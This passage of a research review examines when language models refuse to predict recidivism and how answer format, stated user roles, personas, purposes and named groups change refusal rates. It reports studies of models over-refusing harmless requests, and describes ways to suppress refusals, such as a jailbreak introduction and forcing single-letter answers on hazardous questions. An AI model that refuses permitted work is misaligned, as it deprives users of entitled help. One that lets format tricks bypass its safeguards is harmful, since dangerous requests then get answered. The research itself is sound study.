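Mallari and colleagues published sample replies, a few of which can be sorted by stated reason. The GPT-4o refusal concerns a defendant charged with possessing a controlled substance who has two earlier convictions. It begins with a promise to leave protected traits out of the decision, then lists what the description lacks, including the nature of the earlier crimes, any efforts at rehabilitation and the defendant's personal circumstances. It describes earlier convictions as a common factor in risk assessments, but ends with a refusal to give a definite yes or no and the sentence "More context would be needed for a responsible assessment."

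This is a statement of impossibility, of the type that cites insufficient facts. The reply contains no objection that predicting a person's future crimes is unfair to him, and the word "responsible" is the closest it comes to an ethical reason. The guidelines it mentions are the user's own instruction to ignore protected traits, not company policy. Li and colleagues, who coded refusals of harmful requests, broke ties by choosing the reason closest to the refusing phrase. Here that reason is the missing context, which would fall under lack of capacity in their codebook, so their rule gives the same result.

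GPT-4o's hedged answer is about someone with six earlier convictions and a current felony charge. It begins with almost the same sentence and gives the same objection at greater length, listing missing information such as psychological evaluations and details of family life. It then gives "yes" as the answer if a choice is required, but adds that this shouldn't replace a thorough individual assessment. A coder could reasonably mark that warning as ethical because it concerns how someone might use the prediction, but most of the hedging is again about missing information.

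These two replies are so alike that the difference in outcome may come from the defendants. Six convictions and a felony charge make "yes" an easy guess, whereas two convictions and a drug charge make either answer plausible. If GPT-4o tends to refuse when the evidence is balanced, the missing information it cites would partly reflect real uncertainty. Two replies are too few to establish this, but a researcher with the full set could check whether the human participants were most divided on the defendants GPT-4o refused to predict.

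The prompt may also have helped to produce the complaint. Both replies repeat the instruction to disregard protected traits, so they came from the condition that included it. A model that disregards age and sex has less information to base a prediction on.

The examples from the other two models give no reason for not answering. Llama's published refusal is "I cannot provide a prediction about the defendant's future behavior", followed by an offer to help with something else. Mistral NeMo's example is blank text. None of the non-answers that the team printed or described is an ethical refusal, but the team chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how common each kind was.

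GPT-4o's refusal here differs sharply from its refusals of harmful requests. In Li and colleagues' data, GPT-4o apologized in 94% of its refusals and usually gave no reason. When it refused the question about the defendant, it did not apologize and argued its case for several paragraphs. Searching for GPT-4o's usual stock refusal to estimate how often it declines to predict reoffending would miss this response.

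### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Research on language models and criminal justice has grown since then, but its methods have mostly left refusals out of view.

In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) had models write several separate chains of reasoning about each defendant in the COMPAS data. A second model scored the reasoning for fairness, and a vote weighted toward the fairer chains decided the final answer. The formula assumes that every chain ends in one of the listed answers. If a model writes 32 chains of equal weight, and 20 refuse, seven predict reoffending and five predict no reoffending, a program that skips refusals will return "yes" without showing that most chains refused. The team trained the scoring model on questions designed to expose stereotypes, where the unbiased reply is often that there isn't enough information,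 but the recidivism task doesn't offer that option.

More recently, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on a version of the COMPAS data with 6,172 defendants, sometimes with solved examples and sometimes without. The measures listed in their paper, *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, cover accuracy and fairness but again not refusal, and their formulas give each defendant a predicted label of 1 or 0. Refusals would have been worth measuring in the condition without examples, because nothing there shows the model that a bare prediction is the expected reply.

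*Judging by Appearances?* (Basu, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) also used photos, but asked about bail rather than reoffending. The researchers paired mugshots of Illinois prisoners with the facts of unrelated Indian bail cases and asked four small open models whether the judge should grant bail. GPT-4o mostly refused a comparable request when it had no assigned role. This experiment defines the output as yes or no, so it doesn't show whether these four models ever refused. The models were highly confident in about 68% of the cases where they wrongly denied bail.

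Three other studies used more detailed case material and included some newer models. In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (Farber, 2025), three criminologists and the September 2024 versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini each rated ten invented cases for risk on a scale of 1 to 5, following the general approach of the HCR-20, a guide that professionals use to judge the risk of violence. The chatbots gave higher scores on average than the criminologists. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) compares the same three families of chatbot with judicial decisions in 150 Israeli parole cases involving sexual, drug and violent offenses. In *Computational Clinical Judgment* (Laqueur and Copus, 2026), seven language models assessed the risk of rearrest from the transcripts of 113 parole hearings, and GPT-5 outperformed a conventional statistical model.

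Neither Farber nor the abstracts of the two parole studies mention refusals. The simplest explanation is that none occurred. There is some direct support for this in the HCR-20 pilot, for which Farber reports 30 chatbot assessments, the number expected if three chatbots each assessed all ten cases.

However, the published percentages don't fit that total. With 30 assessments, every share has to be a multiple of 3.3%. Farber gives the share of chatbot scores at each level, from lowest to highest, as 7.7%, 17.7%, 27.7%, 32.3% and 14.6%. Those shares would fit 130 assessments split into 10, 23, 36, 42 and 19. The human percentages don't fit 30 either, as 15% of 30 is 4.5 assessments. The mismatch may just be left over from an earlier draft, but it means readers can't use the figure of 30 to tell whether some assessments were missing or repeated.

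Even 30 answers out of 30 would be consistent with a fair number of refusals in general use. If an event never occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is roughly 3 ÷ n, or 10% for 30 trials. The real limit is higher because three chatbots rating the same ten cases are not 30 independent trials.

In the parole pilot, the researchers report that the chatbots agreed with the human decisions in 56% to 68% of cases, but how they counted any refusals could change those figures. If a chatbot matched the human decision in 90 of 150 cases and declined to answer in 15, its agreement would be 60% with refusals counted as mismatches and 67% with them excluded (90 of 135). That difference of about 7 percentage points is more than half the 12-point range between the study's best and worst results. The chatbots were also recommending for or against parole rather than predicting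 a crime, and a model might recommend release for someone whose future it would decline to predict.

A paper that doesn't mention refusals may still have had them. The strongest evidence for this is Mallari and colleagues' photo experiment, in which GPT-4o refused most of the time until the team gave it the role of a judge. They reported this only in a sentence about their setup. If they had included the judge instruction from the start, or changed the prompt without saying so, readers would not have known that the model tended to refuse. Researchers routinely adjust a prompt until it works, and few publish the versions that failed. Farber's instructions cast the chatbots as clinical criminologists, which may have prevented any refusals that a plainer prompt would have drawn.

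Studies of related tasks do report refusals, sometimes frequent ones. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers asked models to label themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence, and the models refused an average of 44% of requests per experiment. The reason given in most refusals was that the descriptions of violence were too graphic. The models almost always refused passages with explicit language, especially those with a racial slur. The task did not involve prediction, but parole transcripts can contain similar material, so a model that declined to assess one might be reacting to the account of the crime rather than to the request for a prediction. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) also counts refusals, but of requests for help with criminal law.

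Laqueur and Copus found that the justifications GPT-5 gave for its risk assessments did not reliably explain those assessments, so the reasons it gives for declining to make a prediction may be unreliable too.

### The count that is missing

As of December 2026, no published study appears to count ethical refusals to predict recidivism separately from replies that say the prediction is impossible. Li and colleagues separated such reasons, but only for harmful requests. The interview study used keywords to sort its refusals into categories such as graphic violence. Mallari and colleagues have the relevant replies but gave them all the same label.

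Rereading those replies would be of limited help, because the basic question drew so few refusals. At a refusal rate of 1%, a run of 1,000 defendants produces ten. If missing information was the reason given in seven of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of refusals giving that reason would run from about 35% to 93%. The two further runs at temperature 0 would mostly repeat the same ten refusals.

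Estimating the share of refusals that give a particular reason to within ten percentage points takes about 100 refusals. If a model refuses 1% of the time, a researcher would need about 10,000 descriptions to collect that many, more than the 7,214 defendants in ProPublica's two-year file. Fewer would be needed with a prompt that draws more refusals, such as one that includes a photo or an instruction to ignore protected traits. But GPT-4o's published refusal echoes the instruction it received, so the mix of reasons would partly reflect the prompt. To get a useful count, a researcher would need to use several wordings of the question and tally the reasons separately for each.

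## How the form of the question and of the allowed answer changes refusal

How someone asks for a prediction about the man charged with grand theft affects which replies count as answers. "It's impossible to know" doesn't answer a yes-or-no question, but it is a valid answer if the question offers "cannot be determined" as an option.

### Six ways to ask about one defendant

Each question in this table follows the same short description of the man. No published study appears to have compared all six forms on the same defendants, so the last column contains hypotheses.

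| Form | Question | Likeliest non-answer (hypothesis) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open question | "What are his chances of avoiding another arrest over the next two years?" | A discussion of risk factors that never reaches a prediction |
| Yes or no | "Will he be arrested again within two years? Answer yes or no." | "Nobody can predict this" |
| Probability | "How likely is he to be arrested again within two years, from 0 to 100?" | "These facts are not enough", or a noncommittal 50 |
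| Choice with a way out | "Will he be arrested again within two years: yes, no, or cannot be determined?" | "Cannot be determined" |
| Share of similar people | "Of 100 men with this description, how many will be arrested again within two years?" | An objection to stereotyping, or a request for statistics |
| Recommendation | "Should the judge release him before trial?" | An ethical refusal, or "that is for the judge to decide" |

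A yes-or-no answer can't express uncertainty. If a model puts the man's chance of rearrest at 45%, "no" is its best guess, but that guess will be wrong almost half the time. A model could therefore refuse because of the yes-or-no form even if it would otherwise make a prediction. Asking for a probability removes this reason to refuse, because "45%" expresses the uncertainty, but it also lets the model avoid the question by answering 50%. Lin and colleagues left 50% off the scale they gave to human participants. Doing the same with a model will exclude some sincere answers, because about 45% of the Broward defendants had a new arrest and 50% can be a sincere estimate.

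Offering "cannot be determined" as an answer makes expressions of uncertainty easy to count, but it may hide moral refusals. A model that would refuse on moral grounds has no option that fits, so it may pick "cannot be determined", which the researcher will then record as uncertainty. Adding an option such as "I would rather not predict this" might separate the two.

If the model knows only the description, the man's probability of rearrest should equal the share of similar men who are rearrested. A model might estimate 45 in 100 for the group but decline to give a probability for the man. Uncertainty can't explain that difference, so the model is probably reacting to the request to judge an individual. This is probably the most useful of the six comparisons for separating ethical reluctance from doubt.

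A recommendation on release differs from a prediction because it depends on how bad each mistake would be. If someone thinks that jailing a person who wouldn't reoffend is four times as bad as releasing one who would, they should favor jail only when the chance of reoffending is above 80%. Recommending release is therefore not the same as predicting that the person won't reoffend, and a model could do it without making any prediction.

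### Restricting the answer

*No for Some, Yes for Others* has the most detailed test of restricted answers, covering 16 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The three tasks were to decide whether a text was offensive, whether it was polite, and whether one sentence followed from another (the inference task). In the main experiment, the prompt asked how a persona, meaning a certain kind of person such as a Black person or a Christian person, would label the text.

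Each question came in three formats. The unforced format contained only the question. The semi-forced format added "Only answer with the label", and the forced format also added that the model had to pick one of the options. Each format had three wordings, making nine prompts per task.

The table shows refusal rates on the offensiveness task for the five models the paper highlights. The last column is calculated from each model's overall refusal rate and the number of prompts in each format.

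| Model | Unforced | Semi-forced and forced, averaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 61% | 84% |
| Llama 2 13B | 74% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 8% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 52% | under 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40% | under 1% |

The researchers conclude that models refuse more often when nothing forces them to answer, and they list both Llama 2 models as examples. But those two models' overall refusal rates (77% and 87%) are higher than their rates when nothing forced an answer, so unless one of the published figures is wrong, they refused more often when their answers were restricted. One possible reason is that the instruction "Only answer with the label" rules out hedged answers. A very reluctant model that would otherwise have explained its doubts and then answered must either give a bare label or refuse. If so, telling such a model to answer only "yes" or "no" about a defendant could produce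 more refusals.

On the inference task, the format hardly mattered. Llama 2 7B refused between 8% and 10% of the time in all three formats, and no model other than the two Llama 2 models refused more than 0.5% of the time in any format.

Some of the drop in the other three models may be due to the researchers' phrase list, which counts any reply that begins with "No," as a refusal even when it answers the question. Two of the three unforced wordings ask whether a persona "would" classify the text as one thing or another, and a model could reply, "No, a Christian person would not find this offensive." Telling the model to give only the label would remove such replies, which would lower the measured refusal rate.

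A regression in the paper, which pools all models and tasks, fits this explanation. The remaining unrestricted wording begins "A {persona} would label this text as", which doesn't invite a "no". Its odds of refusal were about 19% of those for the first "would" wording, compared with 14% to 23% for the six restricted wordings. Rewording the question without restricting the answer therefore made about as much difference as the restrictions did. The wording may also have changed how often models really refused, and the two explanations are hard to separate because nobody checked the replies by hand.

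The personas caused many of the refusals. Removing the persona from the offensiveness task cut the refusal rate from 17% to zero for Qwen 1.5 32B and from 13% to almost zero for Gemma 2 9B. These two models apparently refused because they were asked to speak for a group, not because they were asked to label offensive text. Averaged across models and tasks, the refusal rate was about 15% for a Black persona and 12% for a white one, compared with about 4% for "a man" or "an able-bodied person". The persona is someone whose opinion the model has to guess, so these figures don't show how a defendant's race would affect refusals.

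Overall, the choice of model affected refusal most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt. That ranking includes several models that almost never refused, so wording could make little difference for them. For Llama 3 8B, the refusal rate was 55% in one format and 8% in another. All these models are now old, and none of the tasks involved predicting what a real person would do, so the results show that format can greatly affect refusal, but not how much it affects refusals to predict reoffending.

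### Starting the reply for the model

Another way to restrict the answer is to write the start of the model's reply, as Mallari and colleagues did with their answer hint. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) describes the same technique with Claude 2.0, an early Anthropic model. The researchers used a language model to help devise questions about 70 kinds of decision that organizations might hand to such a system, including bail. Each question has blanks for the person's age, race and gender, and takes a yes or no answer, where "yes" is always the better outcome for the person.

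When the researchers wrote the opening of Claude 2.0's reply, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word added up to more than 0.99 on average, leaving almost no chance of a refusal at that point. This doesn't show how often Claude 2.0 would have declined if it had written the reply from the start.

The 2023 work tested several ways to make Claude's decisions less discriminatory, including telling it that discrimination is illegal, an instruction Mallari and colleagues later borrowed. If this instruction also made Claude more likely to refuse, the prewritten opening would have hidden most of the effect.

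Answering "yes" helps the defendant in the bail study but counts against him in the reoffending study. A model that generally tends to agree would therefore look lenient in the first and harsh in the second.

### Asking for a number

Models can still refuse when the question asks for a number. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to forecast, as a number, how favorably voters would view the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election. Some models declined, often citing uncertainty about the future or concern about influencing voters. The first reason is a claim that the forecast is impossible and the second is ethical, and both still apply when the answer is a number. Claude 3 Haiku refused to give a forecast for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump, although both questions involved the same kind of uncertainty.

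A recent model can also refuse when the prompt requires an answer in a fixed, machine-readable format. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models read a person's report of the color of a chip drawn from an urn, then return a probability in such a format. When the researchers sent Claude Fable 5.1 one prompt, involving a Black male professor, ten times, they got nine empty refusals and one cut-off fragment. An empty refusal gives no reason, so a coder couldn't tell whether the model refused on ethical grounds. The researchers also count a probability of exactly 0.5 as declining. That rule would work less well for reoffending, where 50% is a plausible estimate for many defendants.

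### Asking for code

In *FairCoder*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 11 models make choices about people by writing code. The prompt contained a short program that scores candidates on relevant qualities, such as a doctor's medical knowledge, followed by a request for a similar program for another job, a college course or a medical treatment. The request listed the details available about each person, including sensitive ones such as race.

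The study's "refusal rate" is the share of replies that leave out the sensitive detail. This differs from the usual meaning, because a program that scores applicants on their skills and ignores race has done the job. A reply with no code at all would presumably count too, so the figure may mix the two. These are the averages across models:

| Decision | Left out race | Left out gender | Left out other details |
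| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | 87% | 80% | Age 81% |
| College admission | 91% | 56% | Parents' degree 77%, parents' income 64% |
| Medical treatment | 77% | 63% | Insurance 73%, income 73% |

In a second task, the models invented high-scoring people as test cases for a program that rates people on a quality such as leadership, or on their likelihood of having an illness. GPT-4o left out gender in 42% of these replies and race in 63%, compared with an average of 79% across all the sensitive details in the first task. Averaged across models, the share of replies that left out gender ranged from 23% when the topic was owning real estate to 48% when it was confidence. So models that mostly left gender out of a scoring rule often included it when they had to invent a person.

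None of the topics was criminal justice. A model that declines to predict whether the man charged with grand theft will reoffend might still write a program that scores any defendant, since that request doesn't single anyone out. This is another hypothesis, but it is important to test because someone could use the program on thousands of people. The tone of the request would probably matter too. Du and colleagues note that earlier researchers asked models to complete a function called "find_disgusting_people", which is the kind of request newer models usually reject.

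### Tests of newer models

Open-ended questions don't by themselves lead to refusals. *HealMed* (2026) asked models open-ended medical questions in nine languages and counted a reply as a refusal only if it refused explicitly and gave no useful content. Out of 3,600 replies per model, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, or about two, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. GPT-4o refused 0.44%, mainly in Swahili and Zulu. This fits the results for the inference task and suggests that a model with little reason to refuse will answer in almost any format.

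*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared formats more directly by giving five models 220 matched questions with and without a list of answers. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded. On a test of whether models resist agreeing with the user's stated opinion, the average score was about 20 percentage points higher without the list. The gap was 33 points for Opus 4.6 but only 3 for GPT-5.2, so a format effect found in one model may barely exist in another.

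These scores measure how safe or correct the replies were rather than how many were refusals. Gringras also used a program to score the listed answers and a judge model to score the open ones, so some of the gap may come from the scoring. No published 2026 study appears to vary only the answer format and count how often models refuse to make predictions about people.

*AgenticSimLaw* (Chun, Elkins and Lee, 2026) came close to having the data needed to show how the form of a question changes refusal. It tested whether models could predict rearrest within three years from survey records on 1,412 young Americans. One prompt asked for an immediate prediction, another asked for reasoning first, and a third added 30 solved examples. In a fourth version, models argued the case as prosecutor and defense, and another model, acting as judge, answered yes or no and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.

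Many replies were malformed, and the researchers treated these as technical failures without checking how many were refusals. The 16 small models in their main group included Dolphin 3, which they describe as uncensored. If Dolphin 3 produced far fewer malformed replies than similar models, that would suggest many of those replies were refusals. Comparing the prompts could also show whether asking for reasoning first gives models more opportunity to decline.

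### Whether a forced choice removes the reluctance

Restricting the allowed answers can get a model to answer a question it would otherwise refuse. The model may still tend to refuse but have no permitted way to do so, or the restriction may prevent that tendency from arising.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* supports the second explanation, at least for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers took questions about hazardous knowledge that the model usually refused in open form and added four possible answers. With this change alone, the probability that the reply would begin like a refusal was still about 50%. When they also told the model to reply with a single letter, it dropped to about 5%. The instruction had a much larger effect than the list of answers. If the same is true for questions about reoffending, requiring a one-word reply may reduce refusals much more than offering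 "yes" and "no" as options.

The researchers also measured a refusal signal inside the model, defined as the difference between its average internal activity on requests it refused and on requests it answered. On the questions it usually refused, the signal was about three times weaker when the model had to answer with a letter, close to its level for harmless questions. When they switched off the ten components that contributed most to choosing a letter, the probability of a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing but accounts for only part of the effect. In the other model, Qwen3 8B, the signal was too weak to support a conclusion, and switching off the components did not restore refusals.

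Earlier work found that language models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model with a weak refusal signal could therefore still represent a question as harmful when the format has kept it from refusing. No published study appears to have looked for signals of harmfulness or refusal in questions about reoffending.

Restricting the allowed answer doesn't always get a model to answer, either. Gringras tried to force a choice in 20 cases with GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, and some replies still didn't include one.

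Researchers would need to compare the replies about each defendant across versions of the prompt to find out how a restriction affects predictions, because the overall refusal rate can stay the same while individual replies change. Suppose a model refuses to predict for 100 of 1,000 defendants on ethical grounds. If a new wording turns all 100 refusals into predictions, but also turns 100 earlier predictions into statements that prediction is impossible, the refusal rate stays at 10% even though 200 replies have changed. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) describes a method that would detect these changes, although it was designed for questions that can't be answered from a picture. The method varies the instructions, separates refusals based on missing evidence from other kinds, and counts how many replies move from one category to another.

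Researchers could then check the forced predictions against the arrest records. The Llama model in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* chose the right letter about as often on questions it usually refused as on those it never refused, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain its refusals. A similar result for defendants would cast doubt on a model's statement that it can't predict their behavior. The statement would be accurate if the model's forced predictions were no better than chance for the defendants it had declined to judge, but clearly better than chance for the rest.

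## How the stated role, the purpose and the person described change refusal

Whether a chat model answers a question may depend on the user's stated role or reason for asking, even if the description of the person and the allowed answers are identical. For example, a model might answer a judge who asks whether a man charged with grand theft will commit another crime, but not a defense lawyer or a curious neighbor, or the reverse. Details about the man, such as his race, may also affect whether the model answers. Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than predicting reoffending.

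### Who the user claims to be

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More*, found that telling a model your profession, as prompting guides often advise, can lead to more refusals in criminal law. They tested four small open models that a court or law office could run on its own computers to keep case files confidential. The prompts came from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful, with 200 each from the categories of violence, sexual content, harm, illegality and unethical behavior.

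The team tested each prompt alone and with several introductions before it. In one introduction, the user claims to be a defense lawyer who needs to understand the matter for a client. In another, the user claims to be legal counsel for a national supreme court, working on an official case. The team adapted this one from prompts that a real supreme court uses. A third is a known jailbreak, which is text designed to bypass a model's restrictions.

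The team's October 2026 paper, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, is an expanded version of the June study rather than a second study. The authors, models, introductions and OR-Bench prompts are the same, and most of the French and German results match once the June counts become percentages. The October version adds a judge model to the earlier phrase matching, and replaces 30 court documents with 1,652 paragraphs from 200 Swiss judgments. The two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence. These are the October refusal rates on the OR-Bench prompts:

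| Model | English, no introduction | English, lawyer | English, supreme court | French, none → supreme court | German, none → supreme court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 16.8% → 46.9% | 16.5% → 53.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 6.3% → 12.7% | 4.0% → 7.4% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 1.4% → 25.1% | 1.9% → 3.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 0.0% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.3% |

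Both papers report a 2- to 20-fold rise in refusals. In English, the overall rise for the three models that reacted clearly was smaller, at 1.4- to 2.6-fold. The largest multiples come from cases where refusals were rare to begin with, such as Apertus in French.

The team concludes that the supreme court introduction has a much weaker effect in German than in French. This holds for Apertus but not for Llama, whose refusals rose slightly more in German. When the models had to extract key information from the Swiss judgments, however, Llama's refusal rate rose less in German (from 26% to 29%) than in French (from 13% to 23%) or English (from 19% to 69%). The effect of language therefore depends on both the model and the text, and the results don't support a general rule about French and German.

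The team also reworded the introductions and retested them on the sexual category in English. Models still refused much more often than without an introduction, but the number of refusals could change a lot. Apertus refused 34 times out of 200 with the original lawyer introduction and 57 times with the reworded one.

The study didn't test an irrelevant claim, such as "I am a baker", so it's hard to tell whether legal authority causes the refusals or whether any personal introduction would. Extra text alone can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma refused slightly less often after the jailbreak than with no introduction. The lawyer introduction also states both a role and a purpose, so the study can't separate their effects. None of the prompts asked for a prediction about a person.

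*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in larger models. It analyzed 2,390 conversations from a US competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the user's authorization, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned authorization mainly when a request sounded dangerous, which could explain the gap. To check, the researchers had the authorization removed from the same requests, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

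This is better evidence that the claim itself matters, but the fall amounts to only around ten refusals, because, judging from the published rates, only about 120 to 150 conversations mentioned authorization. Campbell and colleagues also describe rewriting prompts that models had refused. If they reran only those, some of the fall could be chance, because rerunning refused prompts can lower the number of refusals but not raise it.

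Refusals can also depend on personal details that have no bearing on the user's authority. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B, to write sentences on race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be a Black man. When the instruction was in African American English and mentioned no race, refusals fell almost to zero. The dialect prompts were much more casual than the standard ones, so informality might explain some of that fall. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5's refusals varied with the user's age, gender, ethnicity and favorite sports team. Two relatives of the same defendant might therefore get different replies to the same question, although nobody appears to have tested this.

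### Roles assigned to the model

A prompt can also give the model a role. GPT-4o answered more questions with photos when Mallari and colleagues told it to act as a judge. This may be because predicting reoffending is part of a judge's job, but a role may also reduce refusals when it is unrelated to the task.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups, a classic psychology experiment on favoritism. The model often refused. Adding one sentence giving the model a personality sharply reduced refusals, and the effect was similar whether that personality was warm and cooperative or skeptical and independent. Neither personality carries authority, so GPT-4o might also have answered more often if Mallari and colleagues had given it a role without authority, such as gardener.

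Giving a model a role doesn't always reduce refusals. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer a questionnaire as a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes, but answered all 18 items under each of three other identities, so the refusal was due to the role rather than the questions. In other cases the role makes little difference. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that when 1,115 items Claude Fable 5 had refused were rerun without the clinical role in the original prompt, the model still refused 90.7% of them.

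### What the answer is for

A stated purpose can make the same request look harmless or harmful. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 45 ordinary-looking requests and gave each one a benign and a malicious motive. Someone who asks for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people with. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the requests with each motive and with none. The models often complied when the motive was benign and used various kinds of refusal when it was malicious.

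They also tried 440 requests that look harmful but become acceptable in the right context. The models refused these more often, whatever the motive, though the motive still affected how they refused. A good reason therefore seems to help most when the request is ambiguous. The question about the man charged with grand theft is ambiguous because the user might want to check a published study or decide whether to rent the man a room.

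The purpose can also be implicit in the wording. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) describes an audit that used several wordings to ask for recommendations of doctors, nursing homes and other services. Requests for a list never led to a refusal. Requests for advice, or for whom to trust, had refusal rates between 64% and 84% for doctors and nursing homes. Much the same names could answer either kind of request, but advice implies that someone will act on it. If the same is true in criminal justice, a model might list the facts that make rearrest more likely but decline to say whether a landlord should trust a particular man.

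### Asking models to judge evidence as jurors

*Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (Harrington and Stillwell, 2026) is the closest criminal justice example of a stated purpose failing to get a model to comply. The two University of Oklahoma law school researchers tested whether language models could stand in for jurors. In spring and early summer 2025, they asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 to invent panels of 20 jurors and rate, as each juror, how incriminating a confession was on a scale from 0 to 10.

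Claude usually refused, even when the prompt said the request was for academic research. Gemini refused less often, usually with blank replies or vague warnings about misuse. GPT-4o rarely refused but sometimes added warnings to its answers. The usual objection was that answering might amount to legal advice, which is closer to an appeal to policy than to an ethical refusal or a statement that the task is impossible. Minor rewording often changed a refusal into an answer.

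This evidence is informal, because Harrington and Stillwell describe dozens of trial runs but publish no refusal rates. Refusals were most frequent in April and early May, whereas the GPT-4o result comes from June, so changes to the services could explain some of the difference between models.

For the main study, the researchers recruited about 1,200 people eligible for jury service. Each read about a robbery trial with two defendants, George and William, in which the prosecution presents a statement by George. Depending on the version, George names William as his accomplice, refers to "the other person" or implicates William only indirectly, or William's name is blanked out. Participants rated how much more likely the statement made them to find William guilty. The researchers then gave newer models the same text and each participant's sex, ethnicity, party, income and education, and asked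 them to predict that person's rating.

| Source of rating | Mean absolute error | Average error with direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human participants | 2.03 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |

The authors conclude that all three models did worse than people, but the first column doesn't show that. The human figure is the average distance between a participant's rating and the human average, while the model figures are distances from individual participants' ratings, which are harder to match. If ratings follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen people differ on average by about 1.41 times the average distance from the mean, or 2.9 points here. By that standard, GPT-4.1 predicted a participant's rating better than another randomly chosen participant would have, and Gemini did about as well.

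The last column is stronger evidence of a problem, especially for Claude. When George said "the other person" or the name was blank, Claude's average rating was below 2, while the human average was about 6. In the other two versions, Claude's averages were close to the human ones. Claude seems to have applied a stricter standard to ambiguous evidence, rather than avoiding judgments about William altogether.

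The models also used the personal details less than they were prompted to. In the version where George names William, GPT-4.1 gave a rating of 9 for all 46 Black participants. The authors treat this as a sign that the model reduced people to their identity. But it also gave a 9 for everyone in several income and education groups, so it may have given a 9 for almost everyone.

The article reports that GPT-4.1 occasionally refused, but gives no count of refusals in the main study. By then the researchers had changed the models, required a fixed answer format and given the model the role of a jury simulator, so it is impossible to tell which change made the models more willing to answer.

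### Who the request is about

Models also respond differently depending on which group a request names. The most detailed test is Khorramrouz and Levy's *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, from October 2025. All its prompts were harmful requests, such as asking for an essay on why a certain group should not hold important jobs. The researchers wrote 800 templates with a blank for the group and filled the blank with each of 41 groups in turn, for a total of 32,800 prompts. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using two safety filter settings for Gemini.

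| Attribute | Most refused across models | Least refused across models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nationality | Mexican | American, Canadian, French |
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men, women |
| Religion | Jewish | Taoist |

The exact rates appear only in charts, but the published test statistics can be used to estimate how strongly the group affected the type of reply. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (the group fully determines the reply), the estimates for Llama are about 0.33 for gender and 0.23 for nationality. For GPT-4o, they are about 0.17 for nationality and 0.04 for gender, and only this last difference is not statistically significant. These effects are modest, but differences in the requests can't explain them, because each template was identical apart from the group.

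For harmful requests, a higher refusal rate protects the group named, and the authors object that the models protect some groups better than others. It is less clear whom a refusal to predict reoffending helps. A defendant may benefit if the model would have predicted a new crime, but may lose a favorable prediction if it would have predicted none. So these results can't show whether the higher refusal rates that Mallari and colleagues found for Black and Hispanic defendants were an advantage. They make it more plausible that naming a race can itself trigger refusals, but a neutral description of a defendant is very different from a request for abuse.

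Refusal rates can also differ between groups when the request is not abusive. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) describes an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B was asked to answer a survey about abortion as 627 different women. It refused for 61% of the women who hadn't finished high school, compared with 4% of those with some college education. It also refused for 75% of the women whose race was listed as "Other", compared with 8% of white women.

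Education and race may not themselves cause those gaps. One of the model's stated reasons for refusing was that the woman described was a minor, and teenagers are less likely to have finished high school, so age may explain some of the education gap. Similarly, the Broward defendants' charges and records differ by race, which could explain some of the racial gap.

Unequal treatment also depends on the model. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) checked refusals in one nationality test and found that every confirmed refusal came from Llama 3.1. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that models developed in China refuse the same political request at different rates depending on whether it concerns China.

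### Why a professional purpose can raise or lower refusals

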